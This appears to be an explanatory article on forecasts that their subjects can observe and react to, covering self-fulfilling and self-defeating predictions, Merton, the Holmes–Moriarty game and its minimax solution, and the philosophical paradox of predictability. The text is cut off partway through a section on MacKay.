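# Predictions that the predicted agent can observe and react to

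## Forecasts that reach the agent they are about

A forecast about people can reach them before the event and change how they act. If a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers may switch to it and cause congestion. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses traffic reports as its example of forecasts that make themselves false. A rumour that a sound bank will fail can instead make itself true, because depositors who believe it withdraw their money, and the bank runs out of cash and closes.

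Economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over how much it undermines prediction when agents can react to forecasts about them. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that any economic forecast issued with authority would prompt reactions that made it wrong, and concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasting possible. Later work showed that this conclusion was too strong, because a forecaster can sometimes find a forecast that stays correct after everyone has heard it. The open questions are when such a forecast exists, when none does, and what a forecaster can do in either case.

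### Private and public forecasts

A private forecast does not affect what it is about, because nobody who could act on it learns of it. A forecast is public if the predicted agent learns of it before acting. An agent is a person, group or machine that takes in information and chooses what to do. Even a forecast told to only one person is public in this sense if it concerns what that person will do.

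The response function R gives the outcome R(p) that results when the forecaster publishes forecast p. A public forecast p is correct exactly when R(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of R.

Suppose a traffic service forecasts what percentage of drivers will cross a river by the bridge instead of the tunnel. If nobody published a forecast, 40 per cent would take the bridge, so the correct private forecast is 40. If the service publishes that figure, drivers may ignore it. They may also take a high figure as a sign that the bridge is quicker and choose the bridge, or expect a crowd there and choose the tunnel.

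| Drivers' response | R(p) | Outcome after a forecast of 40 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Follow it | 30 + p/2 | 50 | 60 |
| Oppose it | 75 − p/2 | 55 | 50 |

On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, these rules are a flat line, a rising line and a falling line. Each rule's fixed point is where its line crosses the 45-degree line through the origin.

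A self-defeating forecast turns out false because it was published, and would otherwise have been true. A forecast of 40 is self-defeating both with drivers who oppose it and with drivers who follow it, since the followers overshoot to 50. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because it was published, and would otherwise have been false. A forecast of 60 is self-fulfilling with followers, as is a forecast of 50 with opposers. Either kind of driver can therefore make a forecast come true or fail, depending on the number published.

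A forecast corrected for drivers' reactions can still be wrong, because drivers react to the correction too. If the service expects opposing drivers to turn a forecast of 40 into an outcome of 55, and so publishes 55, the outcome is 47.5. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) trace the old belief that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible to this regress. The regress does not prove that belief, since a forecast of 50 would have been correct from the start. A 1954 theorem gives general conditions under which such a forecast, called a fixed point, exists. There is no fixed point for a contrary agent, which does the opposite of any forecast it receives about its action.

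People often follow or oppose a forecast because of what they expect others to do. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Traffic jams are the standard example for hermits, and bank runs for trackers. R also depends on the share of people who believe the forecaster. If only half of the opposing drivers believe the traffic service and the rest behave as if they had heard nothing, R becomes 57.5 − p/4 and the correct public forecast falls from 50 to 46. A forecaster who misjudges how many people will believe the forecast will therefore publish the wrong number, even if they know how people react to news.

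### How an agent learns a forecast

Someone may tell the agent the forecast, as the traffic service tells drivers, or the agent may infer it from how the forecaster acts. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an insurer who reads a driver's accident record and refuses the driver collision cover. The driver knows from the refusal that the insurer expects another serious accident, may drive more carefully as a result, and so may prove the insurer wrong. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, gives a similar case from a school, where placing a new child in a reading group for poor performers conveys a forecast to anyone who knows what the group is for.

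Finally, an agent who knows what data the forecaster holds can repeat the forecaster's calculation and reach the same conclusion. Harel (2026) points out in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* that publishing a theory can have the same effect as publishing a forecast: farmers who have read and believed an economist's theory of wheat prices can work out next year's price for themselves.

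Repeated calculation is the most troublesome of these channels because secrecy does not prevent it. An agent with the same data and enough computing power can work out the forecast even if the forecaster keeps quiet and behaves as though there were none. Scriven argues that if such an agent also wants to prove the forecaster wrong, the data will not support a correct forecast, even one the forecaster never reveals.

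A forecast can also change events without the predicted agent ever learning it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives the example of a teacher who believes that a student has great ability and teaches that student better or more warmly. The student then does well, without needing to know what the teacher expected. Such a forecast is neither private nor public, since the person who acts on it is the forecaster. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) sees a fundamental difference between reacting to a published forecast and reacting to discriminatory treatment based on an unpublished one, and warns against confusing the two. The insurer's case is close to the border, and counts as a public forecast only because the driver works out what the refusal means.

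### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

The best-known name for this phenomenon, the self-fulfilling prophecy, comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) starts from a maxim of an earlier sociologist, W. I. Thomas, that situations which people define as real have real consequences. Merton illustrates it with an invented bank, the Last National, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency brings workers from two local factories to its counters. The queues grow longer and the depositors more anxious, and by the next day the bank has failed.

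Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the false belief true. In Biggs's account of a bank run, one depositor wrongly believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws money. The withdrawal persuades a second depositor, who does the same, and the two withdrawals persuade a third. Each withdrawal makes the next more likely, and together they make the bank insolvent.

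Merton worried that the outcome hides the mistake. Whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right, and Merton calls the result a "reign of error". The essay applies the idea mainly to race in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and most other jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that strikebound employers offered them. As evidence that exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton observes that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had since admitted Black members.

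Merton explains unequal schooling in the same way, but Biggs reasonably questions whether white Americans would have paid for equal schools if they had come to believe that Black children were equally intelligent. If hatred and fear would have kept the schools unequal anyway, the belief was an excuse and did not cause the result. Biggs also finds the word "false" awkward. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the belief that the crowd was violent was false beforehand. It is easier to ask what would have happened if the police had held back, and the definitions of self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts given above rest on that kind of comparison.

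Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what caused the outcome, a condition that suits sociology better than forecasting. If a traffic service deliberately published a fixed point and told drivers it was doing so, its forecast would fail this condition even though publishing it made it come true.

In "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", Merton mentions forecasts that defeat themselves only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy". He also held that self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts occur only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

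### Buck's definition and the role of belief

In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck offered a stricter account in a paper called "Reflexive Predictions", and took as the standard example an economist who foresees a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers hear the forecast, believe it and turn their land to other uses. The glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little. On Buck's definition, which Harel quotes in full, a prediction is reflexive if and only if it meets four conditions:

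1. It would have had the opposite truth value if its status, as published or unpublished, had been different.
2. The status it actually had was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that influenced the result.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about its status or the effects of that status was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the forecaster, to those who call the prediction reflexive, or to those whom they tell.

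The third condition can apply even to a forecast that is never shared. An economist who keeps a correct wheat forecast in a drawer has still made a reflexive prediction if the growers, on hearing it, would have made it false by reacting to it. The fourth condition makes reflexivity depend partly on what people regard as normal, and Harel's own definition has no counterpart to it.

The second and third conditions require the forecast to work through the beliefs and actions of those who hear it. Later philosophers dropped this requirement. In 1973, George Romanos required only that the way someone formulates and spreads a prediction helps to cause its truth or falsity. Harel gives an example that this looser condition admits. A scholar forecasts how many articles the open journals in a certain field will carry, and publishes the forecast as an article in one of them. This raises the count by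 one, whatever number the scholar forecasts, so a forecast that would have been exactly right is now wrong, even if nobody reads or believes the article. Scriven had agreed with Buck that a forecast is defeated by motivated listeners who understand it and weigh its effects, and not by publication itself.

The requirement of belief makes machines a disputed case. In 1956 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected to Merton with the example of a guided missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss, sends it new instructions, and the missile hits. Buck answered that the missile obeys orders and holds no beliefs. Grünbaum's reply, *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”* (1963), defended the example as a criticism of Merton's claim that such predictions occur only in human affairs. Buck has a point about the example as it stands, because the computer uses the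 forecast and the missile receives only a command. But if the missile carried the computer on board and steered by its own forecasts, Buck's objection would be much weaker. Harel thinks that human beings are the only agents now known to react to beliefs in pursuit of goals, but allows that animals, robots or advanced AI systems could do so in principle.

Merton's comet example also needs a qualification, because people can react to a forecast on behalf of things that, like a comet, cannot react themselves. Decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the animal off its list of endangered species. Harel considers this a clear case of a self-defeating forecast.

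Nobody can observe what would have happened to the leopards without the forecast, so the case is a little less clear than that. Harel proposes comparing a theory's forecasts before people believed it with its forecasts afterwards, which a scientist can check. The comparison is useful evidence, though other things may have changed between the two periods. Harel's definition also requires that the agents' belief explain their reaction and that the reaction be enough to make the forecast fail, so applying it still requires a judgement about causes.

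Chance creates another difficulty for any definition that asks whether publication switched a forecast from false to true. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. An analyst forecasts that Jones will win. If the analyst stays silent, Jones wins only if all ten coins favour Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If the analyst announces the forecast on television, 18 people who had not planned to vote will vote for Jones, and Smith's chance falls to 1 in 1,024. Publication makes Jones's win almost certain but does not guarantee it. Kopec therefore calls a forecast weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event at all, and strongly reflexive if publishing it is sufficient to reverse its truth value.

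### Paths and outcomes

A forecaster can predict the steps that an agent with a goal will take (a path forecast) or the state it will end in (an outcome forecast). An outcome forecast can hold even when a path forecast fails, most clearly when the agent is an optimizer. An optimizer is a system that reaches a small set of target states from many starting points and despite disturbances, by choosing actions for their results. For example, if a commuter who has to be at work by nine hears that the bridge will be jammed, a forecast of their route may fail while a forecast of their arrival time holds. If they hear that the office will be closed, the forecast of their arrival time may fail too.

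## Holmes and Moriarty: two players who each predict the other

When two opponents try to predict each other, each can work out what the other expects and act on it, even if no one publishes a forecast. Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts would make themselves wrong, illustrated this problem with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story.

### The chase to Dover

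In Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Final Problem*, the detective Holmes and his friend Watson take a train from London to Dover, where they plan to board a boat to the Continent. As the train leaves, Holmes sees Professor Moriarty, a criminal who wants to kill him, on the platform. Holmes reasons that Moriarty will do what Holmes would do in the same position, which is to hire a special train to Dover and overtake them. Holmes and Watson therefore get off early, at Canterbury, and watch Moriarty's train go past. Holmes remarks that it would have been a masterstroke if Moriarty had deduced what Holmes would deduce and acted on it.

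Morgenstern first used the chase in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and repeated it in a 1935 article on perfect foresight, according to *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games* (Sakai, 2021). He asked what would have happened if Moriarty had foreseen that Holmes would get out at Canterbury. Moriarty would then stop there too. If Holmes foresaw this, he would stay on the train to Dover. If Moriarty foresaw that, he would go to Dover, which would give Holmes a reason to get out at Canterbury, and the reasoning would start again.

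Each man's best move depends on a forecast of the other's move, and each is a contrary agent who wants to do the opposite of what the other expects. Morgenstern thought that so much reasoning might leave them unable to act, or that the weaker thinker might as well surrender at Victoria Station in London, since the journey would be pointless.

### Morgenstern's case against perfect foresight

Morgenstern was attacking economists who made perfect foresight a condition of equilibrium, the state in which nobody has a reason to change their plans. The 1935 article, which Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* quotes at length, amounts to an argument with four premises:

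1. People with perfect foresight know everything that the others will do, including how the others will react to what they themselves foresee.
2. In equilibrium, nobody who knows what the others will do wants to act differently.
3. Whichever stations Holmes and Moriarty choose, one of them would have done better to choose the other station.
4. Further thought cannot end the regress. Only an arbitrary decision can, and people with perfect foresight would foresee that decision too.

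Morgenstern concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible. He added that the paradox gets worse with more than two people, as in trade, and that examples of it are everywhere.

The argument works for the two men on their trains, provided that each has to pick one station outright. It is much weaker as a claim about economies. In the example of the bridge and the tunnel, drivers also react against what they expect, yet a forecast of 50 per cent comes true because the share of drivers on the bridge can settle at an intermediate value. Holmes has only two stations to choose from. Morgenstern needed to show that trade is more like the chase than the bridge, and the Holmes example alone does not show this. The general answer to him came in 1954.

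Morgenstern also complained that the theory turned ordinary people into demigods. He wrote that if economists meant something less than unlimited foresight, they should say exactly how much less.

### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek's *Economics and knowledge* (1937) defined equilibrium without assuming that people are all-knowing. A society is in equilibrium if its members' plans are compatible, meaning that each person's plan is based on correct expectations of what the others intend to do. In Hayek's example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses, while buyers save up the money for a certain number. If the numbers match, everyone can carry out their plan. The brickmaker does not need to know who the buyers are or why they want houses.

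Hayek describes correct foresight as "the defining characteristic of a state of equilibrium" rather than a precondition for reaching it. Foresight has to be correct only on the points that matter to people's decisions, and the equilibrium lasts only as long as that foresight stays correct. Hayek cites Morgenstern's 1935 article in a footnote. The economist David Glasner suggests on his blog, Uneasy Money, that the article probably prompted this restatement, and argues that Morgenstern had mistaken a definition for a claim about causes.

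Glasner treats correct foresight and equilibrium as equivalent. If Holmes and Moriarty meet only once and cannot randomize their choices, their game has no equilibrium, so correct foresight is also impossible for them. In his view, Morgenstern found a situation that lacks an equilibrium and wrongly took it as proof that foresight and equilibrium are always incompatible. In the terms used for public forecasts, Morgenstern had found a response function without a fixed point.

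Hayek's reply is right about what equilibrium means, but it doesn't explain how people reach it. Hayek admits this, writing that economists care about equilibrium only because they suppose that people's expectations tend to become more correct, and that they were "still pretty much in the dark" about when and how that happens. A brickmaker who makes too many bricks can make fewer next year, but Holmes may not survive his first mistake, so he cannot learn this way, and Hayek's definition gives him no way to choose where to leave the train.

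### The solution of 1944

The mathematician John von Neumann had already published the tool Morgenstern lacked, the minimax theorem, in 1928. He proved that in any two-player game with finitely many moves where one player gains exactly what the other loses, each player has a best strategy, as long as players may use mixed strategies. A player using a mixed strategy chooses actions at random, with fixed probabilities. Sakai recounts that the mathematician Eduard Čech pointed Morgenstern to von Neumann's paper after the 1935 article came out. Morgenstern and von Neumann later met in Princeton, and in 1944 they published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where they solve the chase as an example.

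Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the payoffs that the book gives to Moriarty, and Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* has the same figures:

| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If the men meet at either station, Moriarty kills Holmes and gets a payoff of 100. If Holmes gets out at Canterbury while Moriarty goes to Dover, Holmes is safe for the moment but still in England, and von Neumann and Morgenstern count this as 0. If Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, Holmes escapes to the Continent and Moriarty gets −50. Holmes's payoffs are the negatives of Moriarty's.

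Suppose first that each man has to choose a station outright and that the other finds out. Moriarty's worst result is 0 if he goes to Dover and −50 if he stops at Canterbury, so the most he can guarantee himself is 0. Holmes can lose 100 at either station, so he can't be sure of holding Moriarty below 100. Morgenstern's regress arises from the gap between 0 and 100, because whoever guesses last gets a better result.

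Mixed strategies close the gap. Let m be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. His average payoff depends on what Holmes does:

- If Holmes goes to Dover, it is 100m − 50(1 − m) = 150m − 50.
- If Holmes gets out at Canterbury, it is 0m + 100(1 − m) = 100 − 100m.

The more likely Moriarty is to go to Dover, the higher the first figure and the lower the second. Moriarty has to reckon with the lower of the two, because Holmes may guess the odds and choose accordingly. The lower figure is at its highest where the two are equal:

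150m − 50 = 100 − 100m, so 250m = 150 and m = 0.6.

With these odds Moriarty averages 40 whatever Holmes does.

Now let h be the probability that Holmes gets out at Canterbury. Moriarty's average payoff is 100(1 − h) + 0h = 100 − 100h if he goes to Dover, and −50(1 − h) + 100h = 150h − 50 if he stops at Canterbury. Holmes wants the higher of these to be as low as possible, which again happens where they are equal, at h = 0.6. Moriarty then averages 40 whatever he does. Since Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40 and Holmes can prevent him from averaging more, 40 is the value of the game.

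If the men draw lots independently with these odds, the four possible results have the following chances:

| Moriarty | Holmes | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | Dover | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | Moriarty kills Holmes |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | Moriarty kills Holmes |
| Dover | Canterbury | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Holmes is safe but still in England |
| Canterbury | Dover | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | Holmes escapes to the Continent |

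The chance of a meeting is 48 per cent. The average payoff is 0.48 × 100 − 0.16 × 50 = 40.

### How much the numbers depend on the payoffs

Holmes's odds hold Moriarty's average to 40 whichever station Moriarty chooses, but the chance of a meeting can rise above 48 per cent. If Moriarty always stops at Canterbury, the chance is 60 per cent, and his average is still 40 because he also runs a larger risk of letting Holmes reach the Continent. If Holmes cared only about staying alive, he would do better to toss a fair coin, which keeps the chance of a meeting at 50 per cent whatever Moriarty does.

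Scientific American prefers the solution to having both men toss fair coins, because it raises Holmes's chance of survival from 50 to 52 per cent. By the book's payoffs, however, Holmes does slightly better when both toss coins, since Moriarty then averages 37.5. Holmes cannot count on this, because if Moriarty learns that Holmes is tossing a fair coin, he will go to Dover every time and average 50.

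The payoffs are also a matter of judgement. Doyle's Holmes can still leave England after getting off the train at Canterbury, because he plans to travel across country to Newhaven and take a boat to Dieppe. If Canterbury were as good an escape route as Dover, the 0 in the table would become −50, each man should toss a fair coin, and the value of the game would fall to 25. Sakai doubts that a meeting would mean certain death for Holmes, who beats Moriarty in their later fight at the Reichenbach Falls. Reducing the payoff for a meeting from 100 to 50 raises both probabilities from 0.6 to two thirds. Neither change removes the need for a mixed strategy, because Moriarty still wants to meet Holmes and Holmes still wants to avoid him.

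In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern compare their solution with Doyle's plot. They approve of Doyle making each man do what he is most likely to do, but find it somewhat misleading that Holmes wins completely when the odds favour Moriarty. Holmes, they write, is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. Carter objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with its result, since Holmes will end up either alive or dead. The phrase may be just a joke, but they also recall Morgenstern's old suggestion that the trip is unnecessary because the loser could be named beforehand. Carter is right that this does not follow from the theory, since Holmes has a 52 per cent chance of living and should insist on making the journey.

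Doyle's ending is consistent with the theory, which makes it the most likely of the four results, at 36 per cent. But one journey cannot show what odds a traveller used, or whether he used any, so the ending is not evidence for Scientific American's suggestion that Doyle's characters were following the theory.

### What a forecaster can announce

Suppose a newspaper prints both men's odds before the train leaves. Holmes reads that Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 0.6, and calculates that he will lose 40 on average at either station. Moriarty makes the same calculation about Holmes. Neither can gain by changing his plans, so the forecast can remain correct after both have read it.

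No other odds have this property. If the newspaper gave Moriarty a 61 per cent chance of going to Dover, Holmes would expect to lose 41.5 by staying on the train and only 39 by getting out at Canterbury, so he would get out. Moriarty could predict this and would stop at Canterbury for certain, which would make the newspaper's 61 per cent wrong.

This removes part of Morgenstern's paradox. He had argued that an arbitrary decision cannot end the regress, because people with perfect foresight would foresee it. Drawing lots is an arbitrary decision, but an opponent can know the odds without knowing the result. If the opponent could also foresee the result, the paradox would return in full. The 1944 solution therefore preserves equilibrium by limiting foresight to the probabilities, which also meets Morgenstern's demand that economists say exactly where foresight stops.

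A forecaster who sees Moriarty draw the lot for Dover can privately make a correct prediction of where he will go. If the newspaper prints that prediction in time, Holmes will get out at Canterbury, and Moriarty, knowing that Holmes has read the paper, will want to stop there instead. The forecaster can publish the odds, but has to keep the result of the draw private until it is too late for either man to react.

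The announced odds have another weakness. Once Holmes believes that Moriarty will keep to 60 and 40, both stations are equally good for him, and so is any lottery between them. He therefore has no positive reason to use the odds that the newspaper gave for him. Moriarty is in the same position. In the traffic example, each published number led to one definite outcome, but here the published odds do not lead to any particular response. The forecast could therefore turn out wrong even though neither man had anything to gain by departing from it.

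Holmes does have a defensive reason to keep to his odds. Suppose he reasons that both stations are equally good and gets out at Canterbury out of habit. If Moriarty knows of the habit, he will stop at Canterbury and collect 100. Only the 60–40 lottery holds Moriarty to 40 no matter how well he predicts Holmes. This matters if Holmes fears that Moriarty can read his mind, but not if he is sure that Moriarty is drawing lots with the announced odds.

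Sakai raises a more practical objection. The Japanese game theorist Mitsuo Suzuki had described Moriarty's solution as a lottery with five tickets, three for Dover and two for Canterbury. Sakai cannot imagine Moriarty drawing tickets in the middle of a chase, and thinks that lotteries belong to games people play repeatedly, while bold people act on impulse in a contest that happens only once. That may well describe how people behave, but it does not show that the lottery would be bad advice, since an opponent who understands Holmes's impulses can predict them even in a single contest. If nobody can predict his impulses, Holmes does almost as well by following them as he would by drawing tickets.

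### Can Holmes compute his best reply?

The lottery lets Holmes ignore how Moriarty thinks, but Holmes might still prefer to work out what Moriarty will do and beat him outright. *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind* (Koppl and Rosser, 2002) argues that Holmes's best reply is not computable, meaning that no computer program could find it in every case. The title is a remark Moriarty makes to Holmes earlier in the story.

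If Holmes knows the probability that Moriarty will go to Dover, he can easily choose his best reply. He gets out at Canterbury if the probability is above 0.6, and goes on to Dover if it is below. Working out that probability from Moriarty's way of reasoning is harder. Suppose each man decides by running a program, and Holmes has a copy of Moriarty's. Holmes could run the copy to see which station it selects, but if Moriarty's program works by running a copy of Holmes's, which in turn runs a copy of Moriarty's, neither program will ever finish. This is Morgenstern's regress again, and it matches his guess that the two men might think too long to act.

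Even a cleverer method than running the copy does not solve the problem in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. A method that found the best reply to every possible Moriarty would have to determine what each Moriarty's program will select, including the programs that might run forever.

The game still has an equilibrium. The minimax theorem guarantees a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, and in this game a few lines of algebra can find it using only the payoffs. But no general method can let Holmes reach the equilibrium, or improve on it, by predicting whichever opponent he faces. This supports a more modest version of Morgenstern's claim, that no reasoner has unlimited foresight about every other reasoner.

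The limit matters because the equilibrium strategy is cautious. It protects Holmes against a better predictor, but it does worse than the correct reply to Doyle's Moriarty, who goes straight to Dover. Against him, the lottery loses Holmes 40 on average, while getting out at Canterbury loses him nothing.

The result also concerns methods that must work against every opponent, and Holmes has only one. Many ways of deciding are easy to predict, such as always taking the fastest route. A deadline makes prediction easier still, because it limits how long the opponent's program can run. If Moriarty must choose before his train reaches Canterbury, Holmes could in principle use a faster computer to run a copy of Moriarty's program to the end. Moriarty would then not have enough time to do the same to Holmes, so at most one of them can predict the other completely.

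## An agent that does the opposite of what it is told it will do

Holmes and Moriarty each have to guess what the other expects. An agent that is told the forecast doesn't have to guess, so even a very simple machine can contradict it. For example, suppose a box has a green lamp and a red lamp, and lights one of them at noon. At 11:59 a forecaster enters the colour they predict, and the box then lights the other colour. The response function has no fixed point, so every public forecast of the colour is wrong.

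The box seems to conflict with an old idea about determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intellect knowing all the forces in nature and the positions of all things could calculate the whole future. Such an intellect should know which lamp will light, yet whatever colour it enters will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability and debated it in the 1960s and 1970s. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) revived the debate.

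### From four premises to a contradiction

The argument has four premises:

1. The world is deterministic.
2. A predictor inside the world knows its state and its laws, calculates without error, and therefore forecasts correctly.
3. The predictor has to reveal its forecast to the box before the box acts.
4. The box works.

Let P be the forecast and A the colour the box lights. Premises 1 and 2 give P = A. Premises 3 and 4 give A = not-P. Together they give P = not-P, which neither colour can satisfy. If green is 1 and red is 0, the equation is p = 1 − p. Its only solution is ½, which could be a correct forecast only if the box could give responses between red and green.

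A deterministic device that does the opposite of what it is told it will do is easy to build. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes a box with two buttons and two bulbs, in which the green button switches on the red bulb and the red button switches on the green one. A pair of crossed wires is enough to do this. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) points out that anyone can also write a deterministic computer program that outputs 0 when it receives 1 and 1 when it receives 0.

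The box is also easy to predict for anyone who does not have to tell it the answer. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor announces a fixed default, say "red", if its calculation does not settle on an answer. The box will then light green. An onlooker who knows about the default can write "green" on a piece of paper beforehand and keep it hidden. The predictor can also work out that the box will light green, but if it announces "green" instead, the box will light red. More knowledge or computing power would not help, because the predictor already knows everything relevant.

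Revealing the forecast causes trouble only because of how the box responds. Rummens and Cuypers contrast the contrary box with a "fatalist" mechanism that always does what the forecast says. A third box could ignore its input altogether:

| Box | Lights after "green" | Lights after "red" | Correct public forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Red | Green | None |
| Fatalist | Green | Red | Both |
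| Indifferent, set to green | Green | Green | Green |

In 1968 the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a person reading a "book of life" that correctly describes everything that person will do. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist, but only if the reader's reactions never make any of its forecasts false. Deterministic laws do not guarantee this.

Scriven notes that a contrary agent with n options can prove at most n − 1 forecasters wrong at once. If one forecaster announces green and another red, the box has to make one of them right.

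### An agent that works out the forecast for itself

Scriven's claim about agents who repeat the forecaster's calculation is stronger, because it covers forecasts that nobody announces. The agent is a person, or a suitably programmed computer, for whom proving the forecaster wrong matters more than any difference between the options. Suppose a diner values fish at 10 and soup at 7, and gets another 5 from ordering what was not forecast. If the forecast is fish, soup is worth 12 and fish 10, and if the forecast is soup, fish is worth 15 and soup 7. The diner therefore always does the opposite of the forecast. If surprise were worth only 2, the diner would order fish in either case.

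Scriven's proof assumes that the agent knows all the data the forecaster has and can finish the calculation before having to choose:

1. Suppose the data imply that the agent will choose a particular option, and that this is true.
2. The agent makes the same calculation and learns that the forecaster expects this option.
3. The agent chooses something else.
4. The data therefore implied something false, which contradicts the first step.

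Scriven concludes that the data either contain an error or imply nothing about the agent's choice. Including the agent's contrary motive in the data does not change this conclusion, because the motive is already one of the facts that the forecaster may know.

Scriven proposed a test to a critic who doubted that anyone could do the opposite of a fully informed forecast. Someone guesses whether Scriven will turn left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. A random guess has a one in two chance of differing from what an all-knowing forecaster would have said, so the chance that all the guesses differ over seven rounds is 1 in 128. After seven rounds, Scriven has therefore almost certainly defied at least one forecast that an all-knowing forecaster would also have made. This is good evidence that people can defy an announced forecast, but it does not show that they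 can always work out a forecast that nobody announces.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) targets that gap. Scriven's argument requires that the forecaster can finish its calculation, because otherwise the failure shows only that this forecaster lacks computing power. The agent must also be able to finish, or it cannot learn what to defy. But each has to calculate what the other will calculate, so the more work one does, the more the other may have to do. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish when each is calculating against the other the Compatibility Premise, and find no reason to accept it.

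The premise is easy to overlook because two similar statements are true: for any given agent, a forecaster with enough computing power could finish, and for any given forecaster, an agent with enough computing power could finish. It does not follow that both can finish in the same contest. Similarly, every number has a larger one, but two numbers can't each be larger than the other.

If only the forecaster finishes calculating, the forecast is correct and the agent never learns it. If the forecaster does not finish, it can only guess. Giving the agent unlimited time does not make Scriven's argument work, because the forecaster could have unlimited time too. Then either both would eventually finish, which is the disputed premise, or both would calculate forever and the agent would never choose.

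Lewis and Richardson accept that for every forecaster there is some agent whom that forecaster cannot predict, but they object that this does not establish what Scriven wanted to show, that there is some agent whom no forecaster can predict. Their objection is sound, and the same limit applied to Holmes and Moriarty's copied programs.

### Why a deadline removes the question of speed

The lamp box only has to read one word and do the opposite, without calculating anything about the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers use this to answer the objection about computing power. In their version, the predictor starts work at t₀ and has to print its forecast at t₁. The agent acts at t₂, which leaves it enough time after t₁ to read the forecast and respond.

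Without a fixed time for the forecast, a very fast predictor could wait until the agent no longer had time to react. Rummens and Cuypers think this would hardly count as prediction. Calling a coin toss when the coin is a millimetre from the table is not much of an achievement. If the forecast is due at 11:59, extra speed doesn't help the predictor, because the box responds to the final announcement however the predictor arrived at it.

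With the deadline, the same box makes every predictor's public forecast wrong, however powerful the predictor. This is the strong conclusion that Lewis and Richardson argued Scriven was not entitled to draw. But the result covers only public forecasts. Scriven had also claimed that the forecaster could not make a correct private forecast, and the box example does not show this.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

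Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an embedded predictor, which is part of the world it predicts, from an external one, which observes the world from outside without affecting it. In a deterministic world, the initial state U₀ and the laws fix both the embedded predictor's announcement P and the box's action A, so P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) for some functions g and h.

An external predictor makes a forecast P* that is not an event in the world. Its task adds the equation P* = A, giving three equations for three unknowns, and the predictor can always solve them by calculating A and setting P* equal to it. The embedded predictor's task instead adds P = A, which gives three equations for only two unknowns, and g and h have already fixed both. Whether P equals A depends on how the world works, and with the contrary box P and A always differ.

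The box cannot defy an external forecast, P*. If it did the opposite of P*, its action A would be not-P*, and since P* = A, A would be not-A. Rummens and Cuypers use this contradiction to identify an error in Scriven's proof. The facts may imply what an agent will do even if no one inside the world can derive the prediction and tell the agent without making it false.

No forecaster has ever been completely outside the system being predicted, but scientists often come close enough. Calculating Jupiter's orbit involves moving electrons or ink, which exert a tiny gravitational pull on Jupiter that astronomers can safely ignore. Similarly, a forecast that a pollster keeps in a locked drawer has almost no effect on the vote. Complete isolation would require what the philosopher Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", which lets information out of the predicted system but no influence back in.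 Physics does not allow a perfect one, but hiding the prediction from the contrary box is enough to keep the box from reacting to it.

### MacKay: correct for onlookers, optional for the agent

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued from 1960 onwards that a forecast can be correct for everyone except the person it is about. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a scenario from a 1967 lecture by MacKay, in which the brain works as mechanically as a clock and a computer can read its state without disturbing it.

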